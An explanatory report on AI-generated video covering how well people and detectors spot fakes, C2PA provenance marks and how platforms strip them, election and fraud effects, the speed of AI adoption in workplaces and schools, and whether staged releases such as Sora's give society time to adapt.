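*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports a similar result. Three reviewers judged each of almost 18,000 clips. They correctly identified 60.3% of the generated clips and 71.9% of the real ones, with "uncertain" counted as a wrong answer.

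Researchers separate real ability from a habit of saying "fake" with a measure called sensitivity:

*d′* = *z*(share of fakes called fake) − *z*(share of real clips called fake)

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives a sensitivity of zero. Shykula and colleagues also showed their volunteers two collections of older-style fakes, in which software had swapped or animated a face. Their percentages give these sensitivities:

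| Type of fake | Fakes recognised | Real clips recognised | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped or animated faces (CelebDF++) | 74.5% | 75.5% | 1.35 |
| Swapped or animated faces (DeepSpeak v2) | 69.8% | 72.8% | 1.13 |
| Fully generated clips (DF26) | 52.6% | 76.0% | 0.77 |

The same people did clearly worse on the newer fakes, although they found the real clips about equally easy in all three collections. Xue and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.66. But accuracy was also near chance in earlier research, according to a review of 56 studies cited by Shykula and colleagues. Results also depend heavily on the clips. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 participants got 75.3% right and beat every automatic detector in the test, but many of those fakes had obvious stylistic changes.

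Detection rates also varied widely between generators. Volunteers recognised 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine as fake, although it had the highest viewer rating of the seven generators on Artificial Analysis. They recognised only 25.2% of the clips that LTX 2.3 made from a single frame of real footage. They also called 24% of the real clips fake, so they apparently couldn't tell these LTX clips from real footage at all. LTX is free to download and took about three minutes per clip on one high-end graphics card. Each generator's figure is based on only about 100 to 130 judgements, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

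All these participants knew they were looking for fakes. Someone scrolling through a feed usually isn't looking for them and will probably miss more. But that person can hear the sound, see who posted the clip, and check whether anyone else has reported the event.

### Do people know how bad they are?

Before the test, Xue and colleagues asked participants how many clips they would classify correctly, and the average prediction was almost exactly right. Participants knew the task was hard, but they thought other people would find it harder, and they overestimated their rank among adults by about 13 percentile points.

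Participants who were too sure of individual answers were more willing to share the clips and more inclined to call a clip real. The study can't show that certainty makes people share, and willingness to share was low overall, at 2.4 on a seven-point scale. Still, people who see no reason to check a clip may be the most likely to pass on a fake.

Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to reduce this overconfidence. People who used AI tools more, or rated their own knowledge of AI more highly, were more overconfident on all three of the study's measures. Media-literacy courses could likewise raise people's confidence faster than their accuracy. Labels are more promising. Researchers at the Open University and the University of Colombo found that labelling content as AI-generated informed people that it was fake, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025).

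### Why detectors fail on new generators

A detector is usually a neural network trained on real and fake clips. Researchers often score it by the probability that it rates a random fake clip as more likely to be fake than a random real one, so guessing scores 50%.

Shykula and colleagues tested nine recent detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The detectors scored between 76% and 94% on CelebDF++, but between 44% and 70% on the fully generated clips, where the one that had scored 94% fell to 50%. Some did worse than guessing. One scored 14% on Grok Imagine clips, which means it usually rated the real clip as more likely to be fake.

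The likely reason is that these detectors learned the traces left by particular face-editing tools, and models that generate the whole picture don't leave those traces. Shykula and colleagues tested this by retraining a detector on clips from one newer generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its score rose from 77% to 96% on Veo 3.1 and from 67% to 97% on Grok Imagine, though it had trained on neither. But it didn't improve on Kling 3.0, and it got worse on some LTX clips. When the researchers retrained it on LTX clips instead, its average score fell.

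Other teams report much better results on unfamiliar generators. *EA-Swin* (2026) claims an average accuracy of 97.4%. *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (2026) tested a detector on 29 sets of clips from generators missing from its training data. The detector was 75% accurate on the worst set, six points better than its strongest rival. In both papers, the developers tested their own detectors. *Seeing What Matters* (2025) had likewise reported that older detectors did substantially worse on newer generators, while the researchers' own method held up.

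Even 97.4% accuracy is less useful than it sounds when most clips are real. If *p* is the share of clips that are generated, *H* the share of those that a detector flags, and *F* the share of real clips it flags by mistake, then

share of flagged clips that are generated = *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

If one clip in ten is generated and a detector correctly classifies 97.4% of both real and generated clips, 81% of the clips it flags would be generated. At 75% accuracy, only a quarter of flagged clips would be generated. For the student volunteers in *DF26*, the figure would be a fifth. A platform that removed every flagged clip would take down a lot of real footage.

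*Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) found that videos from better generators aren't always harder for software to detect. The volunteers in *DF26* missed about three-quarters of the LTX clips made from a real frame, yet these were among the easier ones for several detectors to identify. People recognised about three-quarters of the Grok Imagine clips as generated, but most detectors did worse than guessing on them. Human checkers using software should therefore catch some fakes that either would miss alone.

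Chatbots are not a reliable way to check whether a video is real. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

### How provenance marks work

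OpenAI gave Sora 2's videos a visible watermark that any viewer could understand without special software. But people can crop out or paint over a visible mark, and tools for removing Sora's were common within about a week of Sora 2's release. Pro subscribers could also download some videos without the mark.

A hidden watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern in the picture or sound that people don't notice but software can find. It can survive changes such as a screenshot, but it carries little information, and only someone with the right detector can read it.

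Signed metadata holds more detail. The main standard, Content Credentials, comes from an industry coalition called C2PA. The software that makes a file records how it did so, computes a digital fingerprint of the content, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can then check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. But someone can delete the whole record, and OpenAI warns that editing, converting or just sharing a file can remove it. That is why OpenAI now uses both metadata and SynthID for its images.

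A valid C2PA record doesn't show that a clip is true. The World Privacy Forum points out that C2PA isn't built to spot deepfakes or check facts. A genuine recording of a flood could have valid credentials and a caption that names the wrong city.

### Where the marks get lost

In October 2025, The Washington Post generated a video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials metadata, and posted it to eight social platforms. All eight removed the metadata. Only YouTube labeled the video, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to see. So although OpenAI marked Sora videos before any European rule required it to, the marking did little for people who saw them on social media.

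Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, later ran a larger test, posting more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the posts, YouTube about half, and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit.

Developers caused some of the failures. Meta's own AI tool didn't seem to attach Content Credentials, even though Meta helps run the coalition behind them. The version of Sora that OpenAI sold to other software companies added neither the metadata nor the visible watermark. Platforms also check for different labels. According to the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Instagram seems to read an older kind of photo label but not C2PA metadata, and LinkedIn does the reverse.

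Viewers who want to check a clip themselves have few options. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced a public checking tool in May, and the company extended it from images to audio in July. The tool still can't check video, according to the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, but Google's Gemini accepts video. With either tool, failing to find a mark doesn't prove that the content is real, because it may come from another company's model or have lost its mark before reaching the viewer.

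Society identified this risk and chose a response early. Six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began work on Content Credentials in 2021, before the first good text-to-video systems. The delay has been in getting companies to use the standard. Brendan Quinn, who runs the IPTC, told Indicator that platforms could adopt it tomorrow and "simply need the will to prioritize it". Adoption would help people who come across AI clips by accident, but it would do much less against criminals, who can choose an open model and leave out the mark.

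### Did fakes swing the 2024 elections?

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and cited AI as one reason. After that year's elections, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's worldwide database for their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*.

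Researchers found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases they studied. In one, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. The researchers estimated that each of the other 39 could have been made without AI for a few hundred dollars at most, for example by hiring a voice actor. In the American election, simple tricks such as misleading cuts or slowed-down speech were seven times as common as AI fakes.

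Kapoor and Narayanan think AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but no easier to spread, and that misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* also argues that people have overestimated AI's effect on election results.

The database was probably incomplete, since another list had 133 entries, though it covered a longer period. A bigger problem is that the 2024 elections came too early to show what better video would do. They involved cloned voices, fake pictures and early video tools, and Venezuelan journalists used talking avatars to avoid government reprisals. But OpenAI released Sora five weeks after the American election, and the leading text-to-video models didn't yet generate speech along with the picture.

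### The 2026 midterms

The American midterms of 3 November 2026 were a much better test. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 adverts made or altered with AI. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) put the total at 164 by early September. The final count before the vote was close to 300. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that campaigns and their supporters spent more than $187 million promoting them, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. The project says its figures are too low because it finds the adverts through news reports, disclaimers and its own viewing.

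Only 27% of the 220 AI-generated adverts found by 11 October had an AI disclaimer, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed James Talarico, a Democrat in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon.

Both men won. More than 90% of the spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) quotes strategists from both parties who found the adverts forgettable or not decisive. Many were absurd, such as one that showed Democratic politicians hiding in a Trojan horse. Foreign campaigns seem to have reached few people. The analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked networks got most of their attention from their own accounts.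 This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that distribution is the hard part.

But an election result is weak evidence of whether an advert worked. Polls had predicted a large Democratic victory, and the adverts might have narrowed some margins without changing the winner. In the Texas Republican primary, Ken Paxton's supporters used an AI video that showed his rival dancing with a Democrat. Paxton won the primary and lost to Talarico in November, but those results don't prove that the dancing video worked or that the Bible video failed. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and didn't see the adverts.

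The midterms also weaken Kapoor and Narayanan's point about cost. A few hundred dollars may buy a voice actor, but one campaign ad maker said a scene that once cost about $2 million to film can now be generated for about $200,000. Still, predictions of disruption have failed in two American elections, and in the second, campaigns had good tools and plenty of money.

### Fraud and intimate images

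Harm is easier to establish when a fake has a particular victim. In February 2024, Hong Kong police described a fraud in which an office worker paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. The fraud took place before OpenAI previewed Sora.

A fraudster may need to fool only one person, while a political campaign has to change thousands of votes. Four of the 78 cases in WIRED's database were scams that used fake videos of politicians, and Kapoor and Narayanan left them out of their argument about misinformation. They accept that more sophisticated video could make a scam more convincing. If even forewarned volunteers miss nearly half of all fakes, looking carefully is poor protection for someone's savings. Calling the person back on a known number works better because it doesn't depend on how good the fake is.

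Intimate fakes do harm even when nobody believes them. If a woman's classmates share a fake nude of her, labelling it as AI-generated does little to help her. Detection software can help platforms find copies to remove, but this harm could keep growing even if everyone could recognise AI video perfectly. We still lack good figures on how many people intimate fakes have harmed, or how much money fake video has helped criminals steal.

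### Calling real footage fake

Good fakes also help people deny something real, an effect researchers call the "liar's dividend". In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that AI had produced a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at a Detroit airport. Thousands of people had been there, and many other photos and videos showed the crowd. The same claim would be harder to refute if only one witness had filmed the event.

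The volunteers called about a quarter of real footage fake, so many viewers might doubt a true recording even before a politician denies it. Signed metadata from cameras could help, but most phones and cameras in use don't add it. If they did, people might distrust any clip without it, including real footage from older phones.

Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies deepfakes at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger threat is a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results can't show. He may be right. A University of California San Diego survey found that 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the midterms. But news stories about deepfakes can cause worry too, and trust in the media was falling long before AI video, partly because of political polarisation.

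For now, the evidence that fakes have affected elections less than people feared is stronger than the evidence that they have destroyed trust. The second claim is harder to test, but researchers could repeat the *DF26* experiment every year with the same real clips and new volunteers. If the share of real clips that people call fake rose well above 24%, people would be losing trust in genuine video, regardless of any effect on elections.

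## How quickly have workplaces and schools adapted?

People have adopted AI much faster than the organisations they work and study in. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, twelve times as many as OpenAI reported in November 2023. Yet only 18% of the firms the US Census Bureau surveyed around the end of 2025 had used AI in any part of their business.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who reviewed the deepfakes of the 2024 elections, have made the best-known case that AI will not overwhelm society. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI's transformative effects will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean that the effects will be small.

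### Why rapid progress might not mean rapid change

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three steps that people often treat as one: researchers invent a method, companies build it into products, and people adopt the products. Each step happens at its own speed, and AI does good or harm only once somebody uses it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their essay, Narayanan also divides adoption into two stages. In his example, the method is a language model and the product is a code editor. Individuals first use the editor to make simple apps. Software becomes highly personalised only later, once habits and organisations have changed enough.

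They expect the last stage to be slow partly because mistakes can be dangerous. They looked at about 50 ways of using machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. When hospitals tried a newer tool for predicting sepsis, it missed two-thirds of the cases, although it had seemed accurate in its developer's tests.

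Institutions can also be slow to adapt for reasons that better technology doesn't remove. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks.

Workplaces have adapted slowly to new technology before. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam power raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. The industries that used steam were at first too small to affect the whole economy, and factory owners had to move workers into new buildings. Factory owners later had to rebuild their production lines to use electricity, according to the IMF (2025).

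Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should worry less about how fast AI capabilities develop and more about how people use them. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that their reasoning isn't an argument against laws on present harms such as deepfakes and job losses.

### Do the boldest users set the pace?

The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, replied in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will determine the speed of adoption. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT on their phones without asking anyone. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19%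 to 79% in a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer an American Medical Association survey, which also found that most doctors used AI, but counted having it type up dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys can't both describe typical medical practice unless "clinical decisions" covers much more than diagnosis. Surveys that ask only whether someone has used AI will tend to favour Alexander over his opponents, whose case tends to look stronger when surveys ask what people used it for.

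Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples supports both sides. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically. The low figure shows that people can ignore a powerful capability for a long time. But once OpenAI changed the default, people started using it without having to learn anything or reorganise their work.

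Alexander also argues that advanced AI could speed up its own adoption. A company that bought computers in the 1980s needed specialists to install them and trainers to teach the staff, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could do both jobs itself. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he estimates that once AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, there is a 25% chance that it will actually be doing half of them in less than three years and a 50% chance in less than ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after they had become invaluable in them. Even Alexander, a prominent critic of the "normal technology" view, thinks organisations may need a decade, mainly because of regulation.

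The two camps found more common ground than either had expected. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, they agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply, and that it would stop being normal if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. The *AI 2027* camp thought strong AGI more likely than not to arrive in that time, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it soon.

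A later critique, *ai is not normal technology*, similarly argues that gradual effects at first don't prove that AI is like earlier technologies. This is right, so current adoption figures can't settle the long-term disagreement. They can only show how much time institutions have had so far.

### How fast have people adopted AI?

Individuals have adopted generative AI quickly by historical standards. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 and compared AI with earlier technologies, counting from each one's first mass-market product. Nearly 40% had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer 20% after three, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024).

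The working paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* found that generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC. The published version revised this to faster than the PC. It found that 27% of employed people had used generative AI for work at least once in the previous week, but only 10% had used it every workday.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this is a fair comparison. A PC was expensive, while anyone with a browser could try ChatGPT for free. People also used AI much less intensively. An early estimate from the same research put its use at between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. Such light use is a reasonable objection to claims about productivity, but the adoption was still real, and the low price is one reason it was fast.

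They are also sceptical of a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. Most of the apps it compares ChatGPT with were harder to join or, like Facebook, not much use until people's friends had joined. They add that ChatGPT had only about 200 million users a year later, which suggested that it had run out of curious early adopters. That slowdown now looks temporary. ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 1.2 billion in September 2026, doubling its audience about every nine and a half months on average.

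Most people who use generative AI don't use it every day. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people surveyed in May 2026 used it at work or in their personal lives. Nearly 90% of those users did so every week, but only a quarter did so every day, or about 16% of everyone surveyed. Two surveys show use at work still rising towards 50%, while a third shows it falling.

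### How fast have firms adopted it?

The Census Bureau asks American firms about AI every two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and the share that said yes rose from 3.7% in 2023 to about 10% in 2025. It then began asking about AI in any business function, which also covers routine office work, as the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains. The share that said yes immediately nearly doubled. Most of that apparent surge comes from the change in wording, so the figures from before and after it form two separate series.

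On the new question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). When the share was 18%, firms expected it to reach 22% within six months, and their forecasts for early 2025 had also been about right (Federal Reserve, 2026). This looks like ordinary business planning. If AI's capabilities were forcing firms to adopt it in a hurry, their forecasts would probably have been too low.

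Counting firms understates how common AI adoption is among workers' employers, because most firms are tiny. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 study based on the Census survey, puts AI adoption at 18% of firms, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

| Who was using AI | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People using generative AI at all | May 2026 | 62% |
| People using it every day | May 2026 | About 16% |
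| US firms, in proportion to their employees | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% |
| US firms, each counted once | November 2025–January 2026 | 18% |

Among very large firms in finance, information and professional services, between 50% and 60% used AI. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of all firms that had adopted AI used it in no more than three business functions.

Companies' use of AI has grown more than its effect on their profits. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey (2026) found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) also found large gains in some tasks but a minimal effect on productivity across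 the economy. According to the report, further gains would take time and require investment in more than AI.

### Why a faster worker doesn't make a faster company

Software is the best place to look for an explanation, because programmers have adopted AI quickly and face few regulatory barriers. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study found that AI agents increased the number of lines developers wrote eightfold, but the amount of software they released by only 30%.

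A simple formula shows how both can be true. If coding takes up a share *p* of an engineer's time and AI makes it *k* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*)

Earlier studies found that developers spent 9% to 61% of their time coding. If we treat eight times as many lines as eight times the coding speed, developers would work 1.09 times as fast overall at the low end of that range and 2.1 times as fast at the high end. A 30% overall gain corresponds to spending about 26% of the time coding. This estimate is rough because AI may write wordier code and releases differ in size. Even if coding were instant, an engineer who spends 26% of their time on it would be only 1.35 times as fast overall.

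The rest of the job is deciding what to build, testing it and taking responsibility for it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep doing that work even as AI improves. Once AI can make a decision as well as anyone, every competitor can make it too, so people move on to decisions that still give them an advantage. Companies also remain liable for what they ship.

Their opponents would say that *p* will rise as AI learns to do the testing and the planning. If AI could speed up 90% of the job eightfold, the overall speed-up would be 4.7. METR's recent finding that models are still poor at judgement suggests that this hasn't happened yet, but Anthropic's roughly doubled pace of progress suggests that *p* is already well above 30% at some companies. AI companies are unusual workplaces, though, because their staff know the tools better than most people and an error in an experiment does less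 harm than an error in a bank's payment system.

In most other organisations, an individual can adopt AI alone, but the organisation changes only when many people agree on how to share out the time saved. A claims handler who drafts letters twice as fast may just wait longer for a manager's approval, and the manager may need a lawyer to say who is liable if AI gets a letter wrong. The handler's gain is real, but it won't show up in the company's accounts until someone redesigns the process.

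### Film: contracts before cameras

Hollywood's unions won rules on AI several months before OpenAI previewed Sora, its text-to-video model. The Writers Guild of America went on strike in May 2023 and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, in July, and both settled that autumn. Under the writers' agreement, AI can't receive credit as a writer, and a studio can't make a writer use it. The actors won rules on consent and pay for digital replicas of themselves. A studio that wants to use a wholly artificial performer in place of a human one has to notify the actors' union and give it a chance to bargain.

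The unions managed to adapt in advance partly because their old contracts happened to expire at the right time, though William Ogburn had thought that adapting in advance would take a great deal of planning. The new contracts ran until mid-2026, so neither union had a scheduled chance to renegotiate for about two years after Sora appeared in February 2024. The contracts also bind only the companies that sign them. They can't stop an advertiser from replacing a film crew with a text-to-video model, or protect a set builder if studios build fewer sets.

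The first well-known economic response to Sora came from the film-maker Tyler Perry. A week after the preview, he told The Hollywood Reporter that because of what he had seen, he had indefinitely paused an $800 million expansion of his Atlanta studio that would have added 12 sound stages. He worried about the jobs of actors, editors and crew, but he had already used AI to avoid hours of ageing make-up.

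Sora affected plans for construction work in Georgia before customers could use it. Investors act on what they expect, so a technology can affect society before people adopt it.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already introduced. They take this as evidence that executives believe a misleading story. They may be right, but people still lost their jobs because of those forecasts.

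Forecasts of job losses in film have also been easier to find than measurements. In early 2024, the research firm CVL Economics estimated from a survey of 300 entertainment executives that AI would adversely affect about 204,000 American entertainment jobs within three years. "Affect" could mean anything from a changed task to a dismissal. Film employment in Los Angeles fell after 2022, but streaming companies also cut spending on new shows, the strikes stopped production for months, and other places offered generous tax breaks. These changes began before studios could make much use of AI video, and there is no good way yet to tell how many of the lost jobs it caused.

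### Schools: two years to train half the districts

Schools had no time to prepare, because students could use ChatGPT for their homework from the day it came out. New York City's school district, the largest in the United States, quickly blocked ChatGPT on its networks in January 2023, then dropped the ban in May. The ban achieved little because students could still use ChatGPT at home.

Useful responses, such as training teachers, took longer. RAND, an American research organisation, regularly surveys school districts. Its *More Districts Are Training Teachers on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 23% of districts had given teachers some training on AI by autumn 2023, and 48% by autumn 2024, about two years after ChatGPT's release. By then, 39% of high-poverty districts had offered training, compared with 67% of low-poverty ones.

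Rules for students took even longer. In *AI Use in Schools Is Quickly Increasing but Guidance Lags Behind* (2025), RAND found that 54% of American students and 53% of English, maths and science teachers used AI for school, both up by more than 15 percentage points in a year or two. But in this third school year with ChatGPT, only 45% of principals said their school or district had a policy or guidance on AI, and only 35% of district leaders said they trained students to use it.

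Even these figures may overstate how much schools have adapted. A district could say it had trained its teachers after holding one afternoon workshop, and a written policy doesn't show that teachers have redesigned the homework. A student who started a four-year high school in autumn 2022 graduated in spring 2026. If the school took three years to adapt, the changes reached that student only in the final year.

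In *GenAI is Normal Edtech*, the educator Leon Furze (2025) applies the "normal technology" view to schools and argues that its most important point is that progress happens at different speeds. Schools fit this pattern, with one important exception. Schools decide when to buy most of their technology, such as electronic whiteboards, so slow adoption protects students from bad products. But students started using chatbots before schools adopted them, so the schools' slowness didn't protect anyone.

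### Are young workers already losing out?

Companies have blamed AI for many layoffs, but there is little evidence that AI caused them. New York State added a box about AI to the form that employers must file to report mass layoffs. In the first year, more than 160 companies filed the form and none ticked the box. By late May 2026, one company had ticked it, accounting for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers reported, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Companies may have had reasons to leave the box blank, but in a separate survey, 59% of hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounded better than financial trouble.

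Research cited by Narayanan and Kapoor finds that firms respond to AI more by hiring fewer people than by dismissing staff, so layoffs are probably a poor measure of its effect on jobs. Slower hiring would hurt people looking for their first job most. Economists at the Federal Reserve estimate that the number of American software engineers has kept growing since ChatGPT's release, but by about three percentage points a year less than it would have without AI. Over three years, that would leave the profession roughly 9% smaller than otherwise. The estimate leaves out self-employed people, so part of the gap may be engineers who started businesses.

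In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report a larger gap among the young, with employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI 19% below that of their peers. They did not find that AI was displacing workers in general.

Sceptics blame over-hiring by technology companies during the pandemic and the rise in American interest rates that began in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Both would have hit young programmers hard. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, the Yale Budget Lab (2025) found that the mix of jobs Americans do had not changed much faster since ChatGPT's release than it had when computers and the internet were spreading. Some of the shift had begun before ChatGPT came out.

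These findings don't really conflict, because young people in highly exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce and could be doing much worse without visibly changing the national mix of jobs. Interest rates are a more serious challenge to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' interpretation, but they explain the gap less convincingly the longer it lasts. AI probably accounts for part of the gap, though nobody has shown how much.

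### Who has to adopt AI before it matters?

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability alone doesn't determine how much time society has to adapt. In March 2023, GPT-4 could already write a passable school essay or insurance letter. It changed homework within months because students could start using it on their own, but three years later most American firms still weren't using AI at all.

The time available to prepare for AI's effects depends on how many people have to change what they do before those effects arrive. Job losses across the economy would require thousands of companies to reorganise, which has usually taken years and gives governments time to anticipate the losses. A fraud needs only one person to adopt AI. The person paying for a studio expansion can halt it before anyone adopts AI, if they find a preview of the technology convincing enough.

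This also helps explain why AI feels faster than the adoption figures suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide compares AI with the internet of the 1990s, which people adopted in stages as computers became cheaper and connections improved. By the time they had the internet at home, many had already practised using it at work or at a friend's house. A new AI feature can reach hundreds of millions of people on the day it launches, so they have to decide immediately whether to use it. Most decide not to, but teachers and employers still have to plan for those who do.

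## Would slower or staged releases give society time to adapt?

OpenAI waited 298 days between previewing Sora and releasing it, but society got only about four months to prepare for realistic AI video, because the public could use two rival systems, Kling and Dream Machine, by June 2024.

OpenAI's wait was a staged release, in which a developer gives access to a few users first and widens it in steps. Two other proposals also aim to give society more time. One is to build defences against a capability before it spreads, and the other is to slow the development of the most advanced systems. A company can do any of these without the others. For example, OpenAI could hold Sora back while developing a successor as fast as it could.

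### Small steps in public

In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT came out, Sam Altman argued in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than people) would be better than a sudden one. In his view, if companies release stronger systems in stages, people can experience the benefits and drawbacks of each, and governments can write rules while the stakes are fairly low. Altman distrusted planning without that experience because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong.

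Slower or staged releases work best when a weak system causes milder versions of the problems that a strong one will cause. For example, a school that redesigns its assignments because students use ChatGPT to write homework has already made many of the changes it will need for the next chatbot. They work less well for a capability that is harmless until it crosses a threshold, such as finding serious flaws in a power company's software.

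Altman wrote that OpenAI would change its plans if releases did too much to help malicious actors or speed up an unsafe race, and that slowing down might be important to give society time to adapt.

OpenAI previewed Sora before releasing it to the public. It said it was showing its research early to get feedback from outsiders and "to give the public a sense of what AI capabilities are on the horizon". A preview warns people about a capability without letting them misuse it. But they also can't learn from using it, and in the same announcement OpenAI called learning from real-world use a critical part of making AI safer.

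### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that society should prepare for dangerous capabilities to spread. The best model costs more to train every year, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. A high-end gaming chip can often handle a task that needed a world-class computing cluster only a couple of years earlier.

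Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI from criminals by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. She thinks this could work for a while, but would become steadily more invasive and less effective. She compares it to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land had enough in the soil. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that controlling real nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

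Toner calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to prepare for AI-assisted hacking by training the operators of power grids and water systems, getting the best models into defensive software, and planning how to recover from an attack. To prepare for engineered diseases, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and invest in vaccines that work against many viruses. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

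A simple formula shows why the buffer is worthless if nobody uses it. Suppose a defence takes *W* months to build, the work starts *s* months after the capability first appears, and the capability becomes widely available after *B* months. Society is then exposed for

*s* + *W* − *B*

months, or not at all if the result is zero or less. If people start work only when the capability becomes widely available, *s* equals *B* and they are exposed for *W* months, however long the buffer was. A longer delay would postpone the harm without shortening it.

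Toner suggests two ways to gain time. Developers can keep new models private for longer, which increases *B*, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. But if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive within a few years, she is pessimistic about society's chances. She is also much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with that problem.

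### What happened in Sora's 298 days?

OpenAI built several safeguards between the preview and the release, but society as a whole did much less.

| Defence | Progress by Sora's release on 9 December 2024 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's testing | Red teamers in nine countries had tested more than 15,000 generations |
| OpenAI's safeguards | Visible watermarks, signed metadata, content filters and limits on uploading images of people |
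| EU AI Act | In force since August, but with no duty to mark AI video until August 2026 |
| California's ban on election fakes | Signed in September, mostly blocked in October |
| US national law on intimate fakes | None until May 2025 |
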